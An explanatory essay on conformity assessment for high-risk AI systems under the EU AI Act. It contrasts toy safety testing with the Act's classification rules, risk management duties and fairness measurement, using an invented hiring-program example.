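# Conformity assessment for AI systems and the standards it presupposes

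## What conformity assessment is and how it came to be applied to AI

Conformity assessment means showing that something, usually a product but sometimes a process, service, organisation or person, meets requirements set in advance. In the European Union, makers of toys, lifts, radios and medical devices must complete it before they sell them. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and extends the procedure to high-risk AI systems. Roughly, these are systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, schooling and policing. Conformity assessment for toys relies on measurements agreed over decades, but most of the equivalent agreements for AI do not exist yet.

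### The definitions

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international bodies that write technical norms for most industries. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". The legal definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) is almost the same, except that the process demonstrates *whether* the object fulfils the requirements. A note in the ISO/IEC standard also allows for an assessment to show that the object does not fulfil them.

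Conformity assessment compares an object with "specified" requirements, meaning requirements that already exist. ISO/IEC say that in an audit, someone has to define the requirements first so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. An engineer who receives a toy without any requirements can weigh it, take it apart and form an opinion of it, but cannot assess its conformity. A pass also does not show that the requirements were the right ones, since a product can conform fully to a requirement that protects nobody.

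Whether requirements are general or detailed matters a good deal for AI. In the ISO/IEC sense, an inspector checks an object against detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", against general ones. Under these definitions, an inspector could therefore assess a toy against only the sentence "toys must be safe". But the inspector would be relying on judgement rather than measurement, so two competent inspectors could disagree about the same toy.

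The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that supplies the object assesses it, either itself or through a hired consultant working under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does when checking a supplier. ISO/IEC also put consumer groups and regulators in this category. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the object.

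Conformity assessment has separate terms for several activities that people often confuse. Testing determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, such as the force needed to pull off a teddy bear's eye. Inspection adds a finding on whether the object conforms. Certification is a third party's statement that the object has met the requirements. When the supplier makes that statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a specific task. The European Union requires each member state to appoint a single accreditation body, or to use another state's if appointing its own makes no economic sense. The body must operate on a not-for-profit basis, may not sell the services it oversees, and is evaluated by its counterparts in other countries.

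CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two of the European standards bodies, divides conformity assessment into five levels, from the object of assessment to the accreditation body, each with its own standards. Most of this system carries over to AI fairly easily, because the rules for running an honest laboratory depend only partly on what the laboratory tests. Accreditation can establish that a laboratory measures carefully, but someone still has to specify what it should measure and what result is good enough.

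### The European division of labour

European legislators once tried to harmonise technical rules product by product, with the technical detail in the law itself. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product law, traces the move away from this approach to a dispute over Cassis de Dijon, a blackcurrant liqueur that German rules kept off the market because it contained too little alcohol. In 1979 the Court of Justice held that a member state must in principle admit goods that are lawfully on sale in another, and may refuse them only for a legitimate public purpose and by proportionate means. If only a failure to meet "essential requirements" could justify keeping a product out, then legislators could leave everything inessential out of the law. But national authorities now had to accept products they could not vouch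 for and had no reason to trust, so the EU developed its policy on conformity assessment to give them grounds for that trust.

The method dates from the Council of the European Union's *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985), and people in the field still call it the New Approach. Legislators write only the essential requirements, in general terms, and standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, work out the technical detail. A standard they write at the Commission's request is a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, authorities must presume that a product made to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers (the presumption of conformity). Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow them must prove some other way that its product meets the essential requirements. Under the 1985 scheme,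 that proof came from an independent body, as it did where no standard existed. The AI Act does not keep this rule for most of the uses it lists.

The Council of the European Union also required legislators to word the essential requirements precisely enough to create enforceable obligations and to let certification bodies certify products against them "straight away", even without a standard. A missing standard would then be inconvenient, but the law would still work. The European Commission adds conditions for using the approach at all. Legislators must be able to distinguish essential requirements from technical specifications, the products must be similar enough for common requirements to fit them all, and the products or their hazards must be suitable for standardisation. Toys easily meet these conditions. It is much less clear that a program for ranking job applicants and a program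 for reading X-rays are similar enough for common requirements, or that unfair treatment is a hazard that a standards committee can specify.

The New Approach has worked well for regulating physical goods. By the European Commission's count, it produced some 27 directives, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, and each of the 27 opened whole sectors to free trade. In 2008 the EU consolidated the method as the New Legislative Framework, which consists of Regulation 765/2008, on accreditation and the CE mark, and Decision 768/2008, a template for later product laws. The template contains standard definitions, duties for everyone in the supply chain and a menu of assessment procedures that runs from self-assessment to full outside review. The Commission considers market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, the biggest change. The EU strengthened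 it again in a 2019 regulation that applies to 70 product laws.

Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the CE mark to a product, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity with every EU requirement that calls for the mark. For riskier products, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, must first examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system. As a general rule, no public authority examines the product before it goes on sale, so the mark is not a seal of official approval. Authorities make spot checks afterwards and can withdraw a product even if its paperwork is in order. The Council of the European Union foresaw three explanations for such a case: the product does not meet the essential requirements, the manufacturer misapplied the standard, or the standard itself is inadequate.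 To conclude that the standard is inadequate, an authority needs a way to recognise an unsafe product without relying on that standard.

### A toy, from hazard to test

Toy safety is an example of a conformity assessment system with all its parts in place. Its scope is fairly clear. The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, including some that also have other uses. The European Commission's *Toy safety* page lists the risks that the essential requirements cover: physical and mechanical (such as choking), flammability, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactivity.

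Doctors and parents have long known that a small child can choke on a loose part of a toy. The hazard depends on the size of any part that is loose or can come loose. EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, checks this size with a hollow cylinder, 31.7 millimetres across with a slanting floor, that approximates a young child's throat. A toy for children under three fails if any such part fits entirely inside the cylinder, in any position and without squeezing. To find out what can come loose, a technician twists, pulls and drops the toy according to a fixed routine, then tries each detached piece in the cylinder.

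The assessment therefore needs a known hazard, a measurable property, an accepted limit and a repeatable test. Each depends on the one before it, since nobody can set a limit on a property before identifying it. The law can rely on manufacturers to the extent it does because others can repeat the test. Two laboratories that follow the same procedure should get the same result, and so should the manufacturer's own staff. Self-assessment is reasonable when outsiders can easily check it, and an authority that doubts a result can buy the toy in a shop and test it again.

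Of the four, the limit is the most a matter of convention. The danger of choking does not change abruptly at 31.7 millimetres, and some larger objects are dangerous too. Balls are tested with a wider gauge, of about 44 millimetres, because a round object can seal an airway even if it is too big for the cylinder. The limit works because parents, manufacturers and courts accept it and because standards committees can revise it when children get hurt. Such a limit, together with the method of measuring against it, is a standard of safety, meaning an agreed answer to what counts as safe enough. A published technical standard may contain such an answer, but many only set out a process for an organisation to follow.

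The limit need not be a number. Under the EU's new toy safety regulation, as the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises it, a battery small enough to count as a small part must be accessible only with a tool. An inspector can check this by trying to reach the battery by hand. The new rules apply from 1 August 2030, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025), and replace a 2009 directive, which replaced one from 1988. The basic way of checking a toy has stayed much the same through both changes.

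### Why the Commission chose this model for AI

The political impulse to regulate AI was vaguer than the law that followed, and it was not expressed in the usual language of product safety. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces it to "a cryptic few sentences" in a Commission paper for a 2019 summit in Sibiu, and then to Ursula von der Leyen's promise, as incoming Commission president, of legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI.

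The Commission turned to product law largely for practical reasons. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them from the Commission's own documents. Its four authors all work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system from the inside and have some stake in it. AI was being built into products that already had to pass a conformity assessment. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission wanted to spare manufacturers a second, parallel assessment and proposed to work through "the conformity assessment mechanisms that already exist". The proposal of April 2021 did this by building on the New Legislative Framework. Because the AI rules and the sectoral rules then shared the same general principles, the check on the AI could become part of the existing check on the product. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of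 the draft's wording came from the 2008 Decision. The proposed enforcers were the market surveillance authorities familiar from other product law.

This reasoning is strong for AI inside a regulated product, because the maker of a medical device with an AI component could otherwise face two procedures and two sets of paperwork. It is much weaker for systems that are high-risk because of their use. A program that ranks job applicants has no existing product regime to fit into, and it may harm someone's right to equal treatment, which is hard to measure. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a tension in the original proposal, which combined the removal of trade barriers with broad concerns about fundamental rights. Jacobs and colleagues criticize the approach even for products, concluding that its reliance on other product laws produces a risk classification that does not adequately consider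 risks specific to AI.

Perhaps the best argument for the model is that AI changes faster than the EU legislates, and under the New Approach the law can stay general while standards bodies revise the detail. This only helps if the standards bodies know enough to write useful standards. People had long known that toys could choke children when the toy directive was written, but the EU proposed its AI rules before there was comparable knowledge about AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to treat the proposal as "a rallying cry" and to produce the research that useful standards would need. They also reported an estimate that the high-risk rules would cover 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market, and expected some companies to build to those rules worldwide because a single version is cheaper than two.

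Seven articles of the final Act set out the main requirements for high-risk systems, and another requires the provider to run a quality management system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

- **Article 9:** a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10:** training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
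- **Article 11:** technical documentation, ready before the system goes on the market and kept up to date.
- **Article 12:** automatic logging of events while the system runs.
- **Article 13:** enough transparency and instruction for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, to interpret its output and use it properly.
- **Article 14:** a design that lets people oversee the system effectively.
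- **Article 15:** an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- **Article 17:** a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting the product.

Article 17 has a precedent in medical software. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under the EU's earlier medical device directives expected to review a manufacturer's full quality system whenever a device contained software, because nobody can test software exhaustively. Reviewing how the company worked made up for what product tests could not establish. Assessors of AI could make the same substitution, and it is tempting because nobody can test AI exhaustively either.

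Most of the list describes things a provider must do or have, such as logs, documents and procedures, and an assessor can confirm that they exist. Article 15 comes closest to the cylinder test for toys, but it sets no numerical limit. For the program that ranks job applicants, "appropriate" accuracy could refer to how often it rejects people who would have done the job well, or to how much that rate differs between men and women. After choosing a measure, the provider still has to decide what rate is acceptable and whose applications to measure it on. A toy inspector can take for granted a known hazard, a measurable property, an accepted limit and a repeatable test. Which of these exist for AI systems, and for which systems?

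## Deciding which systems and which risks fall under assessment

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. Article 6 contains the classification rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets Article 6 and give dozens of worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them.

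### Article 6 as a decision procedure

A provider can work through the article in this order:

1. Is it an AI system at all? The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Other software is outside it.
2. Is the system a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and does the product have to undergo a third-party assessment? If so, the system is high-risk. This is the product route.
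3. Does the system's intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If so, the system is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption. This is the use route.
4. For a system caught only by Annex III, does it avoid profiling people and meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? If so, the provider may treat it as not high-risk.

The provider checks whether another law requires an outside assessor or whether a use is on a list. It never estimates how likely its system is to hurt someone. Legislators made that estimate in advance for whole categories. This makes the answer easy to reach and fairly predictable, but the answer can only be as good as the other laws and the list.

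### The product route

Annex I lists laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, gas appliances, vehicles and aircraft. An AI system that is only part of such a product counts if it is a safety component.

A component can qualify as a safety component because it fulfils a safety function, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Union kept both grounds in the Omnibus but specified that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control no longer qualify. The legislators said the old definition was unclear and risked covering too much.

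The exclusion is narrower than it looks, because a new Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. One of the European Commission's examples is a program that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but the program is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A program that schedules the heating around a household's habits is not one, since a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill. Door-timing software in a lift can count for the same reason as the gas program, even if its maker only wanted the lift to run efficiently. The Commission wrote these examples for the old definition, but they depend on the part about failure, which the Omnibus did not change, so the amendment probably excludes few systems. It may exclude a convenience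 feature that could damage property without hurting anyone, since the definition mentions property and Article 6(1b) does not.

The product must also be one that has to undergo third-party assessment. This condition covers toys even when the toymaker may lawfully assess them without an outside assessor, so an AI safety component in such a toy is high-risk. Toymakers may do this if they apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Read literally, the condition would exclude their toys, because nobody requires those toys to undergo third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because another provision of the Act deals with exactly these manufacturers and would then have nothing to apply to. The European Commission takes the same view in its draft, and the Omnibus now refers to high-risk systems in products whose makers can opt out of third-party assessment.

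The European Union has moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which also covers vehicles and aircraft. The legislators wanted to avoid overlap between the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. An AI safety component in a machine can still be high-risk, but the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether people who work next to these machines get the same protection depends on how the Commission words those requirements.

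### A classification borrowed from older laws

The European Commission says that the AI Act "does not determine or change the risk profile of a product" and builds on the classes in the sectoral laws. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a critical weakness. Legislators drafted most of those laws without AI in mind, and decided which products need an outside assessor using criteria such as how invasive a medical device is or how big a boat is. A product that was safe enough for its manufacturer to assess may become more dangerous once a learned model controls part of it, but its class stays the same. A recital of the AI Act acknowledges that machinery and medical devices containing AI might present risks that the sectoral laws do not address.

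Some sectoral laws partly make up for this. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of machine-learning components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. This requirement also makes them high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues call this a workaround and found nothing comparable in most of the other laws on the list.

Custom-made medical devices can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category even when they are dangerous. Devices in the higher risk classes normally need third-party assessment, but custom-made ones do not, unless they are implants in the highest class. Under medical device law, custom software that advises on treatment is in the highest class if a mistake could kill the patient. But because it is not an implant, no third party has to assess it, and so it is not high-risk under the AI Act. Its developer therefore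 avoids both third-party assessment and the Act's requirements on data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that the legislators intended this and want it corrected urgently.

The gap may be small for now. Medical device law reserves "custom-made" for devices made on prescription for one patient, so software sold to a hundred hospitals would not qualify. Jacobs and colleagues reply, in effect, that personalised medicine is exactly where developers are likely to use AI.

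The Omnibus corrected the borrowed classification only by narrowing it. A product that needs an outside assessor solely because of something like radio interference no longer meets the condition. The change excludes systems that other laws brought in for reasons unrelated to health and safety, but it does not add the dangerous systems that those laws miss.

### The use route and its exemption

Annex III lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk under this route, however much harm it does, unless the Commission adds it. The Commission reviews the list every year.

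The boundary can depend on who uses the software and why. When an accounting firm screens for money laundering because the law requires it, the firm is acting on its own behalf, so the European Commission places its software outside the law enforcement area. If the police asked the same firm for help with a specific case, the software could fall inside that area.

Ranking job applicants is clearly a listed use. The Commission's draft describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description and lists the top five candidates. It classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A provider cannot avoid this classification by having a person approve the output, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

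Article 6(3) exempts systems that play only a minor part in a decision. A system is exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing the human judgement behind them, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Converting CVs to a common format is exempt, but scoring them for suitability is not. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that also decides which qualifications the job needs is not, presumably because the qualifications determine who has a chance of being hired.

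A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks hiring decisions for consistency loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters who made them.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus reduced the information required for registration. But nobody separately checks whether the exempted system is dangerous. Once a system meets a condition for exemption, the European Commission accepts that the provider may treat it as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

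The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* (2024) that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. The Commission does read the exemption narrowly, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to get around the rules. But an authority must first suspect a misclassification, and the database entry may be the only information it has.

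Some systems that are plainly high-risk will also escape assessment because of their age. After the postponement in the Omnibus, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union, the exemption covers a type of system and not just individual copies, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring program before the date can go on selling the same program without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems that private employers buy. Most companies update their software regularly, so the exemption may matter less for hiring programs than it would for lifts.

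### Which risks the provider has to consider

The provider of a high-risk system must then decide which of its risks to assess, within limits that again come from product law. The provider assesses its own system in isolation, based on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Under Article 9, it must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and must also consider foreseeable misuse. (The next section defines risk.) Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information.

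These limits do little harm for a toy. A toymaker can sew the eyes on more firmly and print a warning on the box, but cannot stop a parent from leaving a toddler alone in the bath. It would be unfair to hold the toymaker responsible for that, and without a boundary the assessment would never end.

Article 9(3) oddly requires less of AI providers the harder a risk is to design away. A provider that knows of a serious risk but cannot reduce it could argue that the risk falls entirely outside its risk management. One answer is that a provider can always eliminate a risk by leaving out the feature that causes it. But the article covers only risks that can be "reasonably" mitigated or eliminated, and the provider will say that giving up its main feature is not reasonable. No court has decided this because the requirements do not apply yet.

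Two academic criticisms concern the approach itself, not just its wording. Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that regulators who choose to treat the harms of AI as risks inherit tools and problems from the fields where risk regulation developed, including a tendency to assume that the technology will be used and to favour measurable harms. In *The EU AI Act* (2025), Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit doubt that the Act can protect fundamental rights with tools made for product safety. A provider may be unable to tell whether a job applicant received equal treatment, because that can also depend on how the employer uses the system's output.

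### Harm that depends on the deployer

A job applicant's outcome depends on the employer as well as the software. Of two employers that buy the same conforming system, one may use its ranking to decide which applications to read first and still read them all, while the other may never look below the top fifty. The European Commission describes employment agencies whose caseworkers may rely heavily on a ranking to get through large volumes of applications, and background checks where human review formally exists but the software's output largely decides who advances. A provider can build in a way to override the system and explain how to use it, but it cannot give caseworkers the time to do so or set up an appeals process at another company.

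The Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Article 27 addresses deployment more directly by requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. These are the right things to ask about an institution, but the duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It usually doesn't cover a private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants.

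Such an employer will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law, since it is profiling people. That assessment overlaps enough with the fundamental rights assessment that the Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of it there. In private hiring, then, an employer's own circumstances get some scrutiny, although mostly through a different law and outside the conformity assessment.

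### Systems with no single purpose

A program that ranks applicants has a clear intended purpose, but a general-purpose assistant can rank applicants, mark essays, draft asylum decisions and plan holidays. For such systems, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the system. If the provider describes it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

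This closes a loophole but leaves the provider with a strange choice. It can accept the classification and show appropriate accuracy for hiring, schooling, policing and every other use on the list, each with its own kind of error, or it can exclude the high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. Most providers will surely prefer to exclude them.

Suppose an employer then uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway. By changing the intended purpose, the employer may legally become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The European Union's Omnibus now requires the original provider to give such new providers technical documentation, tell them about known limitations and failures, and allow them access for testing. But this does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So in the most likely case, the employer has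 to demonstrate conformity, and the original provider, which knows how the system works, has no duty under this rule to help.

Agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions, also make the unit of assessment uncertain. The European Commission treats linked components as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if each would be exempt on its own. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a ranking program into exempt modules. This works well when somebody designed the combination for that purpose, but it is harder to apply when an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy and the agent chooses the tools itself, because nobody put that combination on the market or wrote instructions for it. The Omnibus's list of system types for designating notified bodies places agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies".

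The Act also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and for the most capable models these rules cover risks to society as a whole. They may well make a model safer, but they do not establish how often an assistant built on it rejects a good applicant.

### Harm that adds up across systems

Some harms only appear when many people use the same system, or similar ones. In an invented example that later sections also use, an employer uses a program to rank 100,000 job applications a year and rejects everyone below a cut-off. The program places 5% of the 30,000 qualified applicants below the cut-off, so the employer wrongly rejects 1,500 people.

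Suppose the same people apply to ten employers. If all ten use the same program and it makes the same mistakes each time, a qualified applicant has a 5% chance of being rejected by all ten. If the employers use ten programs whose errors are independent, the chance is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion.

| | One program, identical errors | Ten programs, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
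| Wrongful rejections in total | 15,000 | about 15,000 |
| Qualified people rejected at least once | 1,500 | about 12,000 |
| Qualified people rejected by all ten | 1,500 | practically none |

Both cases produce the same number of wrongful rejections. With independent errors, many people are wrongly rejected once or twice, and nearly all of them still have eight or nine other employers to try, whereas with identical errors all ten employers reject the same 1,500 qualified people. An assessor who tests the program finds a 5% error rate either way, and because the program itself is the same, no assessment of a single product can show the difference.

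Real programs would fall somewhere in between, but even a small overlap in their errors can do damage. Suppose ten different programs each still wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants, and a fifth of those errors fall on the same people every time. Then 1% of the qualified applicants, or 300 people, are rejected everywhere. This could happen if ten providers built their programs on the same general-purpose model and its errors carried over. Discrimination law may not help these people either, because it generally protects people who share a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and these 300 may have only an unusual CV in common.

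The Act does not clearly exclude this kind of harm under Article 9(3), because a provider with ten customers could reduce it by training a somewhat different version for each or adding some randomness near the cut-off. The definition of foreseeable misuse also mentions interaction with other AI systems, but ten employers who each use a ranking program to rank applicants are not misusing it. Article 9 does not expressly require the provider to consider how many customers it has.

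Wider effects on society are even harder to include in an assessment. A provider would struggle to assess, for example, a gradual change in what a whole profession regards as a good CV, because every system contributes a little to the change and no single provider could undo it. The legislators were not thinking only of harm to individuals, though, since Annex III includes systems meant to influence elections.

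The most promising reply relies on the provider's duty to monitor a system after its release. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how the system performs throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. A provider that serves all ten employers might notice that the same 1,500 people keep failing, if its customers share the data and privacy law allows the comparison. The European Union dropped its plan for a binding monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to compare rejections across customers. But if the ten employers buy from ten different providers, no provider has the data to make the comparison.

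## Stating the risk to be assessed

Once a provider knows which risks to consider, it must write each one down in a form that someone else can check. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A sentence such as "the program may treat applicants unfairly" includes neither, and no test could prove it wrong.

### The parts of a risk statement

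In the invented hiring example, an employer's program wrongly rejects 1,500 of 30,000 qualified applicants a year. To test a claim about this risk, an assessor has to know who is harmed (qualified applicants), what the harm is (losing the chance of an interview) and how it happens (the program gives an unusual CV a low score, and nobody reads applications below the cut-off). The assessor also needs the frequency of the harm (5%), the exposure over which it is measured (a year's qualified applications) and a point of comparison.

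A statement of risk also needs a comparison, which is easy to forget. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 1,500 applicants. It halves the harm if recruiters working without it would have wrongly rejected 3,000 of the same applicants, and triples the harm if they would have wrongly rejected 500. The definition of risk in Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act mentions no comparison, so a provider can choose one that makes its system look good or leave it out.

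The frequency is also ambiguous, because the Act does not specify which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares the problem to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean rain on 40% of such days, during 40% of the day or over 40% of the region. Suppose a much better hiring program wrongly rejected only one application in 100,000, at random. It would be correct to put the probability of harm at 0.001%, counting a single application, or at about 63%, counting at least one wrongful rejection in the employer's whole year of 100,000 applications. The paper recommends asking for estimates under several interpretations, because a provider that can choose will be tempted to pick the one that makes its system look safest, a practice the paper calls "risk hacking".

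Estimating probabilities purely from observed frequencies creates a perverse incentive. An unrecorded harm gets a probability of zero, so a provider can lower its estimated risk by recording less. An employer that never reviews rejected applications, for example, will find no wrongful rejections. A more cautious assessor would use the upper end of the range of probabilities consistent with the data, which is higher when there are fewer data.

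The Act also leaves open how to combine probability with severity. The simplest way is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results, which gives the expected risk. On an invented severity scale, a 50% chance of a harm of severity 2 and a 0.1% chance of a harm of severity 1,000 both come to 1. Gasiola and colleagues doubt that the legislators meant this, since the Act bans some practices, such as most live biometric identification by police in public places, regardless of how often they cause harm. They interpret the Act as considering severity first and probability second, and then weighing both against the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. This fits how the Act categorizes systems. Article 9 prescribes no formula for the provider's own risk file.

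### From hazard to harm

The Act's definition of risk is almost identical to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for committees that write safety standards. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For a teddy bear, the hazard could be a small eye that can come off, the hazardous situation a toddler holding the bear when the eye comes off, and the harm choking.

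ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, adds the sequence of events that turns a hazard into a hazardous situation. It also lets manufacturers calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that the hazardous situation arises by the probability that it then leads to harm. Separating the two is useful because they have different remedies. Stronger thread makes it less likely that the toy's eye comes off, while a larger eye makes it less likely that a child chokes on a loose one.

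In the hiring example, the hazardous situation is that a qualified applicant falls below the cut-off, which happens to 5% of qualified applicants. This always leads to harm, because the employer rejects everyone below the cut-off. If recruiters read those applications and reinstated half of the qualified applicants, the probability of harm would drop to 2.5% without any change to the program.

Engineers need a method for finding hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the parts of a product, ask how each part could fail and trace the consequences. They often rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. The method works well for simple products such as teddy bears. In a hiring program, it would find a file converter that loses the second page of a CV, but it would probably miss a bias against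 people who changed careers if the program had learned it from past hiring decisions, because the program would be working exactly as designed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, can find such cases because it looks for inadequate control instead of broken parts. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, every component can operate properly and a loss can still follow. The method has four stages, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies to the most capable AI systems. For the hiring program they could go like this:

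1. The analysts name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them. The loss is a qualified person's fair chance of a job. The hazard is a qualified application below the cut-off that nobody will read.
2. They map who or what controls what, and what information comes back. A personnel manager sets the cut-off, the program scores applications, and recruiters invite the people above the cut-off.
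3. They ask when each instruction could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities: an instruction can be missing, wrong, badly timed or out of order, or it can last too long or stop too soon.
4. They write scenarios that explain how this could happen. The manager chooses a cut-off that suits office jobs and keeps it for warehouse jobs, where good applicants write shorter CVs and the program gives short CVs lower scores.

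The map from the second stage also shows that the employer gets no feedback on the applicants it rejects. It eventually notices if it hires somebody unsuitable, but it never finds out if it rejected somebody who could have done the work.

STPA was designed for accidents, but its definition of a loss is broad enough that *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness. The method takes a lot of expert labour, which is easier to justify for an aircraft than for office software. It also produces scenarios without frequencies, so the provider still has to find out how often each one happens.

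### Uncertain use and contested harms

A provider usually has to estimate that frequency before it knows who will use the system and on what cases. Suppose the hiring program wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants with conventional careers and 23% of those with unconventional ones. The same program then has an overall rate of 5% for an employer where 10% of qualified applicants have unconventional careers, and 11% for one where 40% do. The provider could state the rate for each kind of applicant separately, but only if it has thought of the distinction. Article 9 partly allows for this by requiring providers to evaluate further risks that show up in data collected after release.

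Some of the harms are also hard to define. People can agree on whether a child has choked, but they disagree about what makes a ranking unfair. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) tries to break the Act's requirements into measurable qualities, and defines fairness as the extent to which a system prevents "unjust predictions" about protected attributes such as race or gender. An assessor would have to know which predictions are unjust before measuring this.

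Computer scientists have proposed many numerical measures of fairness, but Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that fairness is not a specific legal term and that some of the measures are mathematically incompatible. For example, one group of 1,000 applicants might include 500 qualified people, and another group of 1,000 only 200. A program that passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group has equal error rates. It passes 450 qualified and 50 unqualified people from the first group, and 180 qualified and 80 unqualified people from the second. So 90% of those who pass in the first group are qualified, but only 69% in the second. As long as the groups differ in this way and the program passes some unqualified people, no adjustment can make both the error rates and the qualified share of those who pass equal across the groups. A developer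 can then report whichever measure looks better, which Meding calls "fairness hacking".

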